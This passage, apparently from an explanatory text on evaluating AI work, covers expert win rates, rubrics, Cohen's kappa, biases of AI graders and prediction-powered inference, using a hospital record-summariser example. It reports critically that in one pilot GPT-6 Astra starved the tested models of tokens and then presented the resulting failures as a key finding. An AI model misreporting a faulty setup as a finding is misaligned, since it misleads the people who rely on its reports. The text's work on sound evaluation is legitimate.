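A win rate also depends on the quality of the human work it is compared with. If the doctor's summary and the AI summary both omit an allergy, a judge may call it a tie, and a tie counts as a success. The human version can also be at an unfair disadvantage. Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of GDPval's tasks are set at a time that has since passed. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, and an AI model with web access can now look up what happened.

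The choice of tasks matters at least as much as the judging. The Remote Labor Index, another benchmark, also has human judges compare AI work with a professional's, and tells them to think like a reasonable client. In February 2026, the top score was 4% on this index and 74% on GDPval. The index consists of real freelance projects that took freelancers 29 hours on average, most of them visual work such as product animations. According to Brand and Burnham, the AI models may also have lacked suitable software. Neither percentage is the share of human work that AI can do. Both benchmarks also give the model a complete description of the task and a single attempt, whereas an employee often has to work out what the client wants. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when the instructions contained less context.

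### Grading with a rubric

The hospital can use a rubric when it has no doctor's summary to compare with each AI summary, or when it wants to know whether a summary is good enough rather than whether it is better. A rubric is a written list of criteria that a grader uses to score an open-ended result. The experts decide on the criteria before they see the work, which makes it easier to judge every piece in the same way.

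Epoch AI graded AI models in this way on tasks from its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that six models attempted 11 tasks in the round published in October 2026. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model received roughly the context a new employee would get, plus a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

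The rubrics listed what Epoch AI expects of its employees, so a score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to AI. The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues say that the work on every task would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a person had submitted it. They also warn that 65% doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to automating the work, because the models may have met the easier criteria. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

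This mistake shows why the view requires experts to judge "with care". A grader who read only the finished report might have accepted the finding, because a faulty setup doesn't show in a well-written paragraph. Averaging rubric scores also has the weakness that made adding up scores a poor rule for the hospital's definition. A summary that fails only the item on serious allergies still scores 95% on a 20-item rubric, so the hospital should make such items compulsory.

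*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in a second round in November met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. Leading on benchmarks therefore did not guarantee work that the organisation would accept from its staff.

With so few tasks, each one has a large effect on a model's average. If the 11 tasks of the October round counted equally, and one model met every criterion on two of them while another met none, those two tasks would add 18 points to the gap between the models' averages.

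The choice of tasks also affects what the October result shows. Epoch AI removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and the organisation now partly automates that step. Removing it made the test more informative about what AI still can't do, but the result that AI failed every task therefore leaves out one it could usually do.

### An expert's own solution as the reference

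For some work, an expert can produce a solution and have a program compare the AI system's solution with it. Horstmann and colleagues did this in their neuroscience study to find out whether a scientist would trust an AI agent's solution enough to use it in place of their own. Since scientists rarely produce identical results, the comparison needs a tolerance, ε, which is the largest acceptable difference.

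They used two rules. Some stages of the analysis had correct labels, for instance for whether a fly was walking in a given frame of video. There they scored both the agent and the scientist against the labels, and the agent passed if

agent's score ≥ (1 − ε) × scientist's score.

In a hypothetical case where the scientist scored 0.90 and the tolerance was 5%, the agent would need at least 0.855. Other stages had no such labels, so the scientist's solution was the reference, and the agent passed if each of its output values was within ε of the scientist's.

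Whether a result passes now depends on the tolerance. Horstmann and colleagues worked with scientists to set one for each task, based on how much valid solutions vary and how much an error would disrupt later stages. They then checked that reasonable changes to the tolerance did not alter the results. They contrast this with a task in another benchmark, where an AI system counting cells in images could pass with an average error of 30 cells. Some images contained as few as nine cells, so a program that always answered "zero" would have been well within the limit on those images.

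Under these rules, nearly all attempts at computing features of the flies' behaviour passed, while no attempts at tracking the animals' bodies did. Each agent tried each task three times, and in 73% of cases all three attempts got the same verdict. The agents struggled most when they had to judge their own work without being given a criterion. They sometimes plotted their results to inspect them, as scientists do, but mostly failed to interpret the plots.

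A reference solution also contains choices that don't affect whether it is correct. A scientist may include a cleaning step out of habit, and an agent that leaves it out may be penalized for differing from the reference. Horstmann and colleagues revised their tests to remove such penalties. They also suggest, but did not try, having two scientists solve the same task and using the difference between their solutions as the tolerance. The hospital could do the same with doctors' lists of important facts. If two doctors' lists typically differ by three items, it makes little sense to fail a summary for differing from one doctor's list by two.

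### Measuring how far experts agree

If experts are the standard, it matters whether they agree with one another. Suppose two doctors each judge the same 100 summaries, with these invented results:

| | Second doctor accepts | Second doctor rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **First doctor accepts** | 70 | 10 |
| **First doctor rejects** | 10 | 10 |

The two doctors agree on 80 summaries, and each accepts 80% of the summaries. Two people who each accepted 80% at random, without reading anything, would both accept 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% and both reject 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they would agree on 68% by chance.

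Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *P* is the observed agreement and *C* is the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (*P* − *C*) / (1 − *C*) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375.

The doctors achieved a little over a third of the agreement possible beyond chance. Bean and colleagues used a similar score in their review of benchmarks, but they assumed that a guesser would choose every answer equally often. Under that assumption, chance agreement is 50% and the doctors' score rises to 0.6. Anyone who reports a kappa therefore needs to say how they calculated chance agreement.

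Kappa also depends on how common each verdict is. If both doctors had accepted 40 summaries, both had rejected 40, and each had accepted 10 of the 20 they disagreed on, they would still agree on 80%, but Cohen's kappa would be 0.6. If both had accepted 80, with no summaries rejected by both and the other 20 split in the same way, they would again agree on 80%, but kappa would be slightly below zero. So kappa may fall when a supplier improves its summaries until doctors reject hardly any, even though the doctors judge as carefully as before.

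The hospital can conclude from a kappa of 0.375 that the doctors agree more often than they would by chance, given how readily both accept summaries. With only 100 summaries, the margin of error is wide, roughly from 0.13 to 0.62. The hospital can't conclude that either doctor is right, or that 80% of the summaries are valid. The table also shows that the second doctor accepts 87.5% of the summaries the first accepts, but rejects only half of those the first rejects. The hospital mostly wants to know about bad summaries, and one doctor's rejection is a poor guide to whether another would reject the same summary.

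Much higher kappas are possible when the categories are clear. For *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), two reviewers independently sorted 730 recommendations about AI evaluation by type, intent and similar features. Their kappas were between 0.865 and 0.895 for the features where each recommendation could have only one label. But sorting recommendations is easier than judging whether a piece of professional work is good.

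Experts in GDPval who had each spent an hour on the same pair of documents often disagreed about them. They agreed with one another 71% of the time, and an AI grader that OpenAI trained to judge as they do agreed with them 66% of the time. If every comparison had two equally likely outcomes, chance agreement would be 50% and a rate of 71% would give a kappa of 0.42, but the exact value would differ because the experts could also call a tie.

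### Disagreement as error and as information

One can treat this disagreement as error. On this view, each expert is trying to see the same quality, and each sometimes misses something because of tiredness, haste or a misread instruction. In *Eight reports, one bar*, Schipper (2026) describes judging entries to an AI safety competition, reading seven reports in one long evening and an eighth the next day. A script showed that Schipper's standard had dropped by three quarters of a level along the way. This is only one judge and eight reports, but nobody would call the later standard a second legitimate opinion.

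Adding judges helps if their errors are independent. For example, if three doctors each reach the right verdict on 80% of summaries, the majority will be right on about 90%. But adding doctors doesn't correct a mistake they all make. If they all read the summaries in the same order and grow more lenient towards the end, averaging their scores preserves the advantage of the last summary. Giving each doctor a different order makes most of this error independent, so averaging reduces it.

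Random error also pulls a win rate towards 50%. Suppose AI work is better in 80% of pairs and each expert recognises the better piece 82% of the time, which would produce about the level of agreement that OpenAI observed. The AI wins when its work is better and the expert sees it, or when its work is worse and the expert misses it, so its win rate is 0.80 × 0.82 + 0.20 × 0.18, or 69%. A score near 50% can therefore mean that AI and human work are equally good or that the judges couldn't tell which was better.

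All this assumes one right verdict, but disagreement can also mean that several ratings are defensible. Suppose nine out of ten general practitioners accept a summary, but nine out of ten cardiologists reject it because it leaves out the details of an old heart scan. The average approval is 50%, which describes neither group. Adding more doctors would make this figure more precise but no more useful. The hospital should report the two groups separately, and perhaps ask the supplier for two kinds of summary.

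The hospital can find out why its doctors disagree by asking for their reasons and by quietly giving them some summaries twice. A doctor who judges the same summary differently the second time has probably made an error, but if two doctors each repeat their own verdicts and still disagree, they probably want different things from a summary.

A panel that discusses cases until its members agree can also separate disagreements caused by overlooked facts from differences of judgement, if the hospital organises it properly. Each doctor first judges alone and writes down why, and then they compare notes. Some disagreements disappear when one doctor points to a line in the record that another overlooked. Others remain after everyone has seen the same facts. A panel that has to produce a single verdict must still settle these, possibly by deferring to its most senior member. The agreed verdict looks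 more certain than a split vote but may be no better founded, so the hospital should keep the first votes. It could also give the same summaries to a second panel. If the two panels unanimously reach opposite verdicts, a panel's unanimity is weak evidence that its verdict is right.

The evidence favours looking for legitimate reasons why experts disagree before treating their disagreement as error. Averaging their judgements is easy and often right, but it hides the disagreement that would show when the average is wrong.

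### Reporting agreement instead of accuracy

Regulators of medical tests have long had to deal with judges who may be wrong. In 2007 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued guidance on how developers should report studies of diagnostic tests. Ideally a developer compares a new test with a reference standard, the best available way to establish whether a patient has the condition. The developer can then report the test's sensitivity (the share of patients with the condition who test positive) and its specificity (the share of patients without the condition who test negative).

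Often developers can compare a new diagnostic test only with another imperfect test. The FDA then tells them to report "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement" instead of "sensitivity" and "specificity". These are the shares of the other test's positive and negative results that the new test matches. They are calculated the same way as sensitivity and specificity, but they don't show how often the new test is correct, because both tests may be wrong when they agree and the new test may be right when they differ.

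The two doctors' verdicts can be reported in the same form. With the first doctor as the comparison, the second has a positive agreement of 87.5% and a negative agreement of 50%. The hospital could likewise say that its doctors accepted 85% of the summaries, and state the doctors' specialties and instructions, rather than claim that the summariser is 85% accurate. The supplier should reword its 92% claim in the same way.

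The FDA also warns against re-examining only the cases where two tests disagree. Suppose a pharmacist and a doctor agree on 80 out of 100 summaries, and a senior consultant settles the other 20. If the consultant sides with the pharmacist on half of them, the pharmacist's score rises from 80% to 90%. Tossing a coin would raise it by about as much, because re-examining only the disagreements can raise the score but never lower it. It also leaves unchecked the 80 summaries on which the pharmacist and the doctor agreed, where both may have made the same mistake. Re-examining a random sample that includes some of those 80 would be more informative.

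The FDA guidance does allow a developer to construct a reference standard, for example from criteria that an expert panel sets, as long as the new test plays no part in it. But a patient either has a disease or doesn't, while there may be no such fact about whether a summary is "useful". This makes it even more important to report who agreed with whom.

### When experts misjudge the work

Experts may prefer work that looks like their own. In the Dutch comparison of discharge summaries, reviewers trusted the physicians' summaries more often than the AI model's, although they had not been told which was which. They may have noticed real omissions, or they may have recognised and preferred a colleague's way of writing. We can't tell which from the ratings alone. A hospital could test for this preference by asking reviewers to guess who wrote each summary, then checking whether the summaries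 they attributed to doctors scored higher regardless of who wrote them. It could also have an editor rewrite both kinds of summary in the same style before the review.

Reviewers' general strictness is easier to correct for than favouritism. METR did so by mixing human-written patches in with the AI ones, but this doesn't remove favouritism, because a reviewer who prefers human work will be stricter with the AI patches.

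The more serious worry is that experts can't recognise work that is better than they could do. When AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, professional commentators at first thought one of its moves in the second game might be a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and the move became famous. Similarly, under Horstmann and colleagues' rule for stages without labels, an agent that analyses the data better than the scientist did would fail if the improvement moved its result far enough from the reference. Their rule for stages with labels avoids this problem because an agent can score higher than the scientist and still pass.

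Patwardhan and colleagues say that GDPval has no upper limit, because OpenAI can replace the human baseline with the work of ever stronger models and keep comparing. But the judges are still people, and at some point they may no longer be able to tell which of two excellent documents is better.

Defenders of expert judgement can reply that recognising good work is often easier than producing it. Many more people can follow a short proof of a hard theorem than can find one. Experts can also go beyond their first impression by asking for the sources of a claim, rerunning a calculation, or checking one step at a time, all of which would have helped with GPT-6 Astra's faulty experiment. This reply works where the expert can break the result into parts and check them. It is much weaker for a long-term plan or strategic advice, which may be bad even if every step looks reasonable.

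The worry is fairly small for the record summariser, because the hospital doesn't need summaries better than its doctors could write, and a doctor with enough time can check each sentence against the record. The main constraint is that the hospital's experts only have time to judge a small share of each day's summaries.

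## Using AI models as graders

An AI grader, an AI model that scores another model's results, could read all 300 of the hospital's summaries every day, along with the records behind them. Researchers often call this method "LLM-as-a-judge". Its supporters mostly accept human judgement as the standard, but argue that people are too scarce and too slow to apply it to every result, so a model should do it for them.

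The term "LLM-as-a-judge" comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which used AI models to grade chatbots' answers to open-ended questions. Most of the questions had no reference answer, a rule-based program could hardly grade the answers, and collecting people's preferences was expensive. According to *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026), the 2023 paper found that GPT-4 agreed with human evaluators more than 80% of the time, about as often as two human evaluators agreed with each other.

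AI graders may also make results easier to repeat. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) points out that developers now evaluate models continuously during training, when it is impractical to wait for human raters who disagree with one another. *EuroExec* (2026), which tested AI models on decisions that European executives face, considers human evaluation the best way to assess open-ended work. But it acknowledges that adding newer models to the comparison will become infeasible without repeating the whole study, because the experts will no longer be available. A hospital that keeps its grading model and prompt unchanged can use the same grader on next year's summariser.

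### From rubric to score

*Agent-as-a-Judge* defines a grader's verdict as

verdict = *J*(*x*, *C*),

where *x* is the result to grade and *C* is everything else that the evaluator gives the grading model *J*. For the record summariser, *x* is a summary. *C* contains the patient's record, the rubric, instructions on how to answer, and perhaps a few summaries that doctors have already graded. A change to any of these can change the verdict.

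The hospital first has to decide whether the grader sees one summary at a time or two. Comparing pairs takes much more work as the number of systems grows, because 10 summarisers make 45 pairs and 20 make 190. Grading one summary at a time avoids this, but *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* warns that it may miss subtle differences, and that its scores are likely to shift more than pairwise results if the grading model changes.

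Grading on a ten-point scale may be no more informative than grading pass or fail. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* describes an earlier benchmark, ELITR-Bench, in which GPT-4 graded answers from 1 to 10. Compared with human scores, its grades fell into only three distinct groups: 1 to 2, 3 to 5, and 6 to 10. An answer graded 9 was therefore not reliably better than one graded 7. For this reason, *Conversation-as-Data RAG* uses a scale of 0, 1 and 2.

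A language model used as a grader gives every possible grade a probability, and the program that records the score usually takes the most likely one. Suppose the grader gives one summary a 95% chance of a 2 and a 5% chance of a 1, and gives another a 50% chance of a 2, a 45% chance of a 1 and a 5% chance of a 0. Both summaries get a 2, although the second grade is far less certain. Averaging the grades, weighted by probability, gives 1.95 and 1.45 instead. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that the average consistently did better than the most likely grade in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*.

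The hospital should also ask for the grader's evidence, such as the line in the record that contradicts the summary. A doctor can check a line much faster than a whole record. A program should first check that the line is in the record, because AI graders sometimes make up quotations. Caban's *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) had three AI models answer questions about 55 research papers and quote the sentence behind each answer. Between 8% and 10% of the quotations did not appear in the papers.

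### Known biases

AI graders respond to features that have nothing to do with quality. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) measured 12 such biases by altering the material graders saw and comparing their verdicts. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older model, had a susceptibility rate of 66.0% for length and 52.8% for answer order. Better models were also biased, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was still highly susceptible to several of the biases.

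The direction of a bias depends on the grader. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini strongly favoured whichever answer came second. An evaluator can detect this by showing each pair in both orders and counting how often the verdict changes. Treating the changed verdicts as ties removes much of the bias, but this method requires twice as many gradings. An evaluator can also estimate the bias and correct for it. With a Llama model as the grader and a budget of 120 comparisons, the researchers found 61% of the best items with this correction, up from 50% without it. When they also improved how they chose the pairs, they found 82%.

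Length matters less for the record summariser, because every summary has about 250 words, but a grader's bias towards its own output could matter more. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) cites earlier findings that models rate their own outputs more favourably than those of other models. If the supplier built the summariser on the same model that the hospital uses as a grader, the scores may be too high. The hospital can choose a grader from another developer, although models from different developers may still share some mistakes.

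Even the examples in the prompt can bias a grader. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) gave a grader four examples with the answers "yes" or "no". The grader accepted too many results when three of the answers were "yes", but did not become correspondingly stricter when three were "no". The evidence for this asymmetry is thin because each balance of examples was tested with only one set per dataset, though a smaller test with a single example suggested the same asymmetry. A hospital that illustrates its rubric mainly with good summaries could therefore raise the pass rate by accident.

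Most of these measurements come from models that developers have since replaced. Newer graders may have smaller biases, but a hospital can't assume so. *EuroExec* tried one frontier model as a grader and, at the first attempt, reproduced the biases described in earlier research. A grader may also have biases that nobody has looked for, so even a hospital that avoids the known ones needs to compare the grader's verdicts with those of its doctors.

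### Comparing the grader with people

Suppose the hospital picks 1,100 summaries at random and has the grader judge them all. Doctors also judge 100 of them, without seeing the grader's verdicts. These are the invented results for those 100:

| | Doctors pass | Doctors fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Grader passes** | 78 | 12 |
| **Grader fails** | 2 | 8 |

The grader agrees with the doctors on 86 of 100 summaries, but it passes 12 of the 20 that the doctors fail. Agreement is still high because the doctors pass the other 80, so a grader that passed everything would agree with them on 80. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, is only 0.46.

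Real graders also do worse on kappa than their rates of agreement suggest. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* reports a kappa of 0.17 to 0.36 between the grader and people, compared with 0.69 among people. Caban cites a study in which two human annotators had a kappa of 0.835 with each other. A GPT-4o-mini grader had a kappa of 0.567 with people, and a group of three AI models did worse, at 0.432.

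A grader can also agree with people on most results and still give an inaccurate average. Dorner and colleagues show that if a grader agrees with people on a share *r* of the results, its pass rate can be too high or too low by as much as 1 − *r*. With 86% agreement, the error could be up to 14 points in either direction. The errors for two models could go in opposite directions, so agreement alone guarantees the right ranking only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − *r*), or 28 points. The best models often differ by two or three points, so guaranteeing their ranking this way would take about 99% agreement for each model.

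### When several ratings are defensible

All these comparisons assume that the doctors' verdict is correct. For some summaries, the same doctor may consider both "pass" and "fail" reasonable. For example, a summary may omit that the patient had a mild reaction to an antibiotic ten years ago. This omission could change what the doctor prescribes, depending on what the appointment turns out to be about, and the rubric doesn't specify which possibilities to consider.

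*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas et al., 2025) uses the term "rating indeterminacy" for cases where more than one answer is reasonable. This differs from ordinary disagreement because a single rater may find several answers reasonable. Evaluators usually hide it by telling each rater to choose one answer, which is called a forced choice. They can instead let raters mark every answer they consider reasonable, which gives a response set.

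Forced choices can lead a hospital to choose the wrong grader. In an invented example, 60 of 100 summaries are clearly good, 10 are clearly bad and 30 are defensible either way. Doctors who have to choose cautiously fail all 30. Grader A judges every clear case correctly but passes the 30 doubtful ones, so it agrees with the doctors on 70 summaries. Grader B passes all 10 clearly bad summaries but fails the doubtful ones, as the doctors do, so it agrees with them on 90 and the hospital would choose it. If the hospital had asked for response sets, it would have seen that grader A identified the 30 doubtful cases, and could have decided to send those to a doctor.

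Collecting more forced choices doesn't show which answers each rater considers reasonable (their response set). If 70% of doctors pass a summary, it may be that 70% think only "pass" is reasonable and 30% think only "fail" is, or that all of them consider both reasonable and 70% lean towards "pass". Guerdan and colleagues prove that response sets can't be worked out from forced choices unless the instructions tell raters what to do when several answers fit.

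They tested how much this matters with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models as graders. Graders chosen by the usual forced-choice methods performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with response sets. In an earlier version of the analysis with eight models, Mistral Small was the best grader of toxic comments, but the usual method ranked it second worst. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the usual method ranked first, made decisions that were 30% less consistent with people's.

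These figures depend on how people are assumed to settle doubtful cases. The datasets contained only people's forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to simulate the human response sets, and they did so under a range of such assumptions. In simulations where people rarely considered a second answer reasonable, some of the better forced-choice measures did almost as well as the new one. The 31% is therefore the worst result, and a hospital whose rubric leaves little room for doubt would lose much less.

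The simplest remedy is to add a third answer, "could be either", and say exactly when to use it. Where that isn't possible, Guerdan and colleagues recommend collecting response sets, in which raters mark every answer they consider reasonable. For each possible answer, the evaluator compares the share of people who marked it with the grader's probability of including it, then averages the squared differences. An evaluator who already has forced choices can collect both kinds of rating on a small sample. In their experiments, 100 items worked almost as well as a full set. Response sets take raters more effort, though, so each rating may cost more.

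### Correcting the grader's average

The hospital can estimate what share of its summaries is good even if the grader misjudges some of them, as long as it knows how far the grader's average is from the doctors' average. It can estimate that difference from the 100 summaries that both have judged.

Write *H* for a doctor's verdict and *G* for the grader's, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. For any summary, *H* = *G* + (*H* − *G*), so the same is true of the averages:

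average of *H* = average of *G* + average of (*H* − *G*).

The hospital can estimate the first term on the right from many summaries, because the grader is cheap, and the second from the few that doctors have judged. With *N* summaries that only the grader has judged and *n* that both have judged, the estimate is

(1/*N*) Σ *Gᵢ* + (1/*n*) Σ (*Hⱼ* − *Gⱼ*).

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed this approach in *Prediction-Powered Inference* for scientists who have many machine predictions and few trusted measurements. The approach is now known by the paper's title. Survey statisticians had long used the same formula for averages, calling it the difference estimator. Angelopoulos and colleagues extended it to medians, regressions and other quantities. The grader doesn't have to be accurate, because the second term removes the grader's average error whatever the cause.

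Suppose the grader passes 900 of the other 1,000 summaries, or 90%. Among the 100 that doctors also judged, the doctors passed 2 that the grader failed and failed 12 that it passed. The doctors' pass rate minus the grader's is therefore (2 − 12)/100, or −10 points, so the corrected estimate is 80%.

The two terms come from separate samples, so their variances add up:

standard error = √(var(*G*)/*N* + var(*H* − *G*)/*n*).

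The grader's verdicts have a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The gap is nonzero in 14 of 100 cases and averages −0.10, so its variance is 0.14 − 0.01 = 0.13. The standard error is √(0.09/1,000 + 0.13/100), or about 3.7 percentage points. The doctors' 100 verdicts alone also give 80%, with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/100), or 4.0 points. The hospital would need about 115 doctors' verdicts to reach 3.7 points without the grader. The 1,100 machine grades therefore save about 15 doctors' verdicts, or about six hours of work if a doctor takes 25 minutes per record.

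That is a small gain, and more machine grades would hardly increase it. Even with 100,000, the standard error would still be 3.6 points, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 100 summaries in the second term. The grader's own average is 10 points too high, even though its standard error is less than one point.

A poor grader can even make the estimate less precise. Suppose the grader passes 80% of the summaries, as the doctors do, but disagrees with them on 20 out of 100, with ten errors each way. Its average is correct, but the standard error after the correction is 4.6 points, worse than the doctors' 4.0. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by adjusting how much the estimate relies on the grader. In the form that Dorner and colleagues give, the estimate is *λ* times the corrected figure plus (1 − *λ*) times the doctors' own average, and the best weight is

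*λ* = cov(*H*, *G*) / ((1 + *n*/*N*) × var(*G*)).

In the main example, the covariance is 0.78 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.06, so *λ* is 0.06/(1.1 × 0.09), or about 0.61. The estimate remains 80% and the standard error falls to 3.5 points, so the machine grades now improve precision as much as about 29 more labels would. In practice the hospital has to estimate the weight from the same 100 summaries, so it can't be sure of getting the whole gain.

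The correction relies on two conditions that the hospital could easily break. First, the 100 summaries must come from the same population as the 1,000. If the doctors save time by choosing short records, and the grader is more lenient with long ones, the correction will be too small. Second, the grader must be developed without using the 100 summaries. If the hospital rewrites the grader's prompt until it agrees with the doctors on those summaries, the gap between the grader's and the doctors' grades will look smaller there than elsewhere. The hospital should use a separate set of cases to test the prompt.

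Another correction uses the two kinds of error separately. The grader passes 97.5% of the good summaries (78 of 80) and 60% of the bad ones (12 of 20), so

grader's pass rate = 0.60 + (0.975 − 0.60) × true pass rate.

A grader's pass rate of 90% again gives a true rate of 80%. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses this relation to convert a required true rate into the pass rate the grader must reach. If the hospital wants at least 85% of summaries to be good, the grader has to pass at least 92%, plus a margin for uncertainty. The margin needs to be wide here because the 60% figure comes from only 20 bad summaries and could easily be off by 20 points. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also accounts for the two error rates in its estimate, and reports that most existing evaluations either treat a grader's verdicts as the truth or apply rough corrections.

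A correction for one summariser may not suit another. Suppose the grader passes 90% of the summaries from each of two suppliers, but this overstates the true rate by 10 percentage points for the first supplier and by only 2 for the second, whose summaries are written in a plainer style. The true rates are 80% and 88%. If the hospital subtracts 10 points from both, it will wrongly conclude that the two suppliers are equally good. For this reason, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) considers comparisons between models more fragile than estimates for one model. The hospital therefore needs doctors' labels for each supplier's summaries, and new labels whenever a supplier changes its model.

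### How much a grader can save

Dorner and colleagues asked how many human labels the best possible correction could save. They first proved that no unbiased method can do better than prediction-powered inference with the best weight, if the human labels and machine grades come from random samples and every verdict is pass or fail. The method makes each human label worth at most

1 / (1 − *ρ*²)

labels, where *ρ* is the correlation between the human and machine verdicts. In the hospital's example, *ρ*² is 0.25, so 100 labels can never be worth more than about 133, however many summaries the grader reads.

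Their main theorem concerns a grader that is no better than the model it grades. If the grader agrees with people at least half the time, but no more often than the model's results are good, then *ρ*² is at most 0.5. Adding the grader to a set of human labels then helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would.

The limit holds even for a grader that agrees with people 99% of the time, because the grader's mistakes can be as numerous as the bad answers. Suppose a model gives 90 good answers out of 100 and the grader agrees with people on 90. The grader makes ten mistakes, and there are only ten bad answers to find. It might find all ten but wrongly fail ten good answers. Half its rejections would then be false alarms, and each human label used with the grader would be worth 1.8 human labels alone. Or it might pass everything, which also gives 90% agreement but no information.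 As models improve, bad answers become rarer, so a grader has to make fewer mistakes to remain useful.

A weak grader can also misrank models that are better than it is. A grader that scores answers by comparing them with its own marks a model down whenever the model is right and the grader is wrong. Dorner and colleagues prove that, when each question has two possible answers, this reverses the ranking of all models that are right wherever the grader is right. On MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark with four possible answers to each question, the order of the models changed a great deal even though GPT-4, the grader, answered 84% of the questions correctly. Human experts who can't recognise work better than their own have much the same problem.

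In experiments on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions for chatbots, the savings were usually well below the limit. They exceeded a factor of two only when leading models graded the far weaker Llama 2 7B. When Dorner and colleagues let the grader express uncertainty instead of choosing pass or fail, the savings grew, but they stayed below a factor of two when the graded model was at least as good as the grader. Earlier studies of prediction-powered inference had found that it was rarely equivalent to having more than 50% extra labels.

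The models in these experiments are old, but the theorem applies to any models that meet its assumptions. The assumption most likely to fail is that grading is about as hard as the task itself. Where checking a result is easier than producing it, as defenders of expert judgement say it often is, a grader can be more reliable than the model it grades. If it makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from two to four. Developers with plenty of labelled data can also train a specialised grader. Stratified sampling, in which the evaluator divides the cases into groups and samples from each, might help a little, but in the experiments it rarely exceeded a factor of two either.

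The hospital's grader makes 14 mistakes per 100 summaries and the summariser makes 20, so the grader is slightly better than the theorem assumes. That raises the theoretical limit to about 2.9, but the actual limit is still 1.33 because the grader misses so many bad summaries. A better grader might do well at checking whether the record supports each sentence, which is easier than writing the summary. Noticing an omission is harder, because the grader has to read the whole record and decide what matters, as the summariser did.

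### When the human labels are wrong

Prediction-powered inference uses the doctors' verdicts to correct the grader's average, so if the doctors are judging the wrong thing, the corrected figure will be wrong in the same way. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* as part of a broader critique. They argue that people adopted AI graders on four assumptions that nobody had tested enough: that the graders can stand in for human judges, that they are capable evaluators, that they scale, and that they are cheap.

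Chehbouni and colleagues' main example is SummEval, a benchmark of summaries with human ratings that many researchers use to show that AI graders agree with people. The original raters saw five summaries at once and rated the fluency of individual sentences from 1 to 5. A later study gave an AI grader a different definition of fluency and a scale of 1 to 3. Another kept the definition but defined one star as "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder. A third gave no definition. Because the people and the graders had different instructions, a high correlation between their scores is hard to interpret. Chehbouni and colleagues also cite evidence that graders often score by a different definition of a criterion than the one in their instructions, and fail to separate criteria such as fluency and relevance.

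Given the criticism of human ratings, agreement with people can't establish an AI grader's validity until somebody has shown that those people were judging the right thing. The criticism isn't a reason to prefer people to AI graders, because people's verdicts have the same weakness. The hospital's written definition of a useful summary helps, provided that the doctors and the grader receive the same one. The assumptions about scale and cost also look weaker once the hospital counts the human labels it needs for every new model.

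Errors can also enter before anybody grades anything. Caban studies benchmarks for AI agents, in which a model may write the tasks, another may play the user, and a third may grade the outcome. The proposed rule is

*V* ≤ *V*₁ × *V*₂ × *V*₃,

where *V* is the validity of the whole evaluation, and the other terms are the validity of the tasks, the simulated users and the grading, each between 0 and 1. With invented values of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.75, the evaluation keeps at most 42% of its validity, although no single stage loses more than 30%.

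Studies have found problems with the tasks, the simulated customers and the grading. Caban cites a study of ten agent benchmarks that found flawed tasks in seven of them. On one benchmark, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks. In another study, replacing the model that played the customer changed the agents' success rates by up to 9 points. Of the 55 papers that Caban surveyed, 26 reported no measure of agreement corrected for chance. Caban chose the papers to illustrate different failures, and five of them had no ratings to report on, so this isn't an estimate for the whole field.

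Caban calls the formula a heuristic, and the 42% shouldn't be taken literally, because the three values are different statistics and there is no proof that multiplying them gives the share of validity that remains. The formula also assumes that the stages fail independently. If models from one company write the tasks, play the users and grade the results, they may share errors that don't show up in any of the three values. Caban could not calculate the bound for the five benchmark set-ups in the paper, because none had a usable measurement of the grading.

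Good grading can't make up for bad tasks. Suppose that, to protect privacy, a hospital tests its AI summariser on patient records that another AI model has written. Prediction-powered inference would then estimate what doctors think of summaries of artificial records. Those records may be tidier than real ones, and more labels from doctors wouldn't reveal the difference.

### Official guidance

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, published *Best Practice*, a guide to automated testing for independent evaluators. It recommends that evaluators compare an AI grader's verdicts with human judgements on a representative sample and check the grader for bias. They may also use several graders or rubrics, calculate how well these agree, and apply prediction-powered inference. Evaluators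 should log the grader's work as well as the tested model's, so that others can see how the grader reached a score.

Under the guidance, evaluators have to justify using automated grading, because it can lead them to measure qualities that a machine can easily score instead of the quality they care about. Caban's survey shows how this could happen. Caban and three AI models independently noted which measure of agreement each paper reported. This information is printed in the paper, and their answers matched well, with a score of 0.834 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The score fell to 0.536 when they had to judge whether that measure suited the study.

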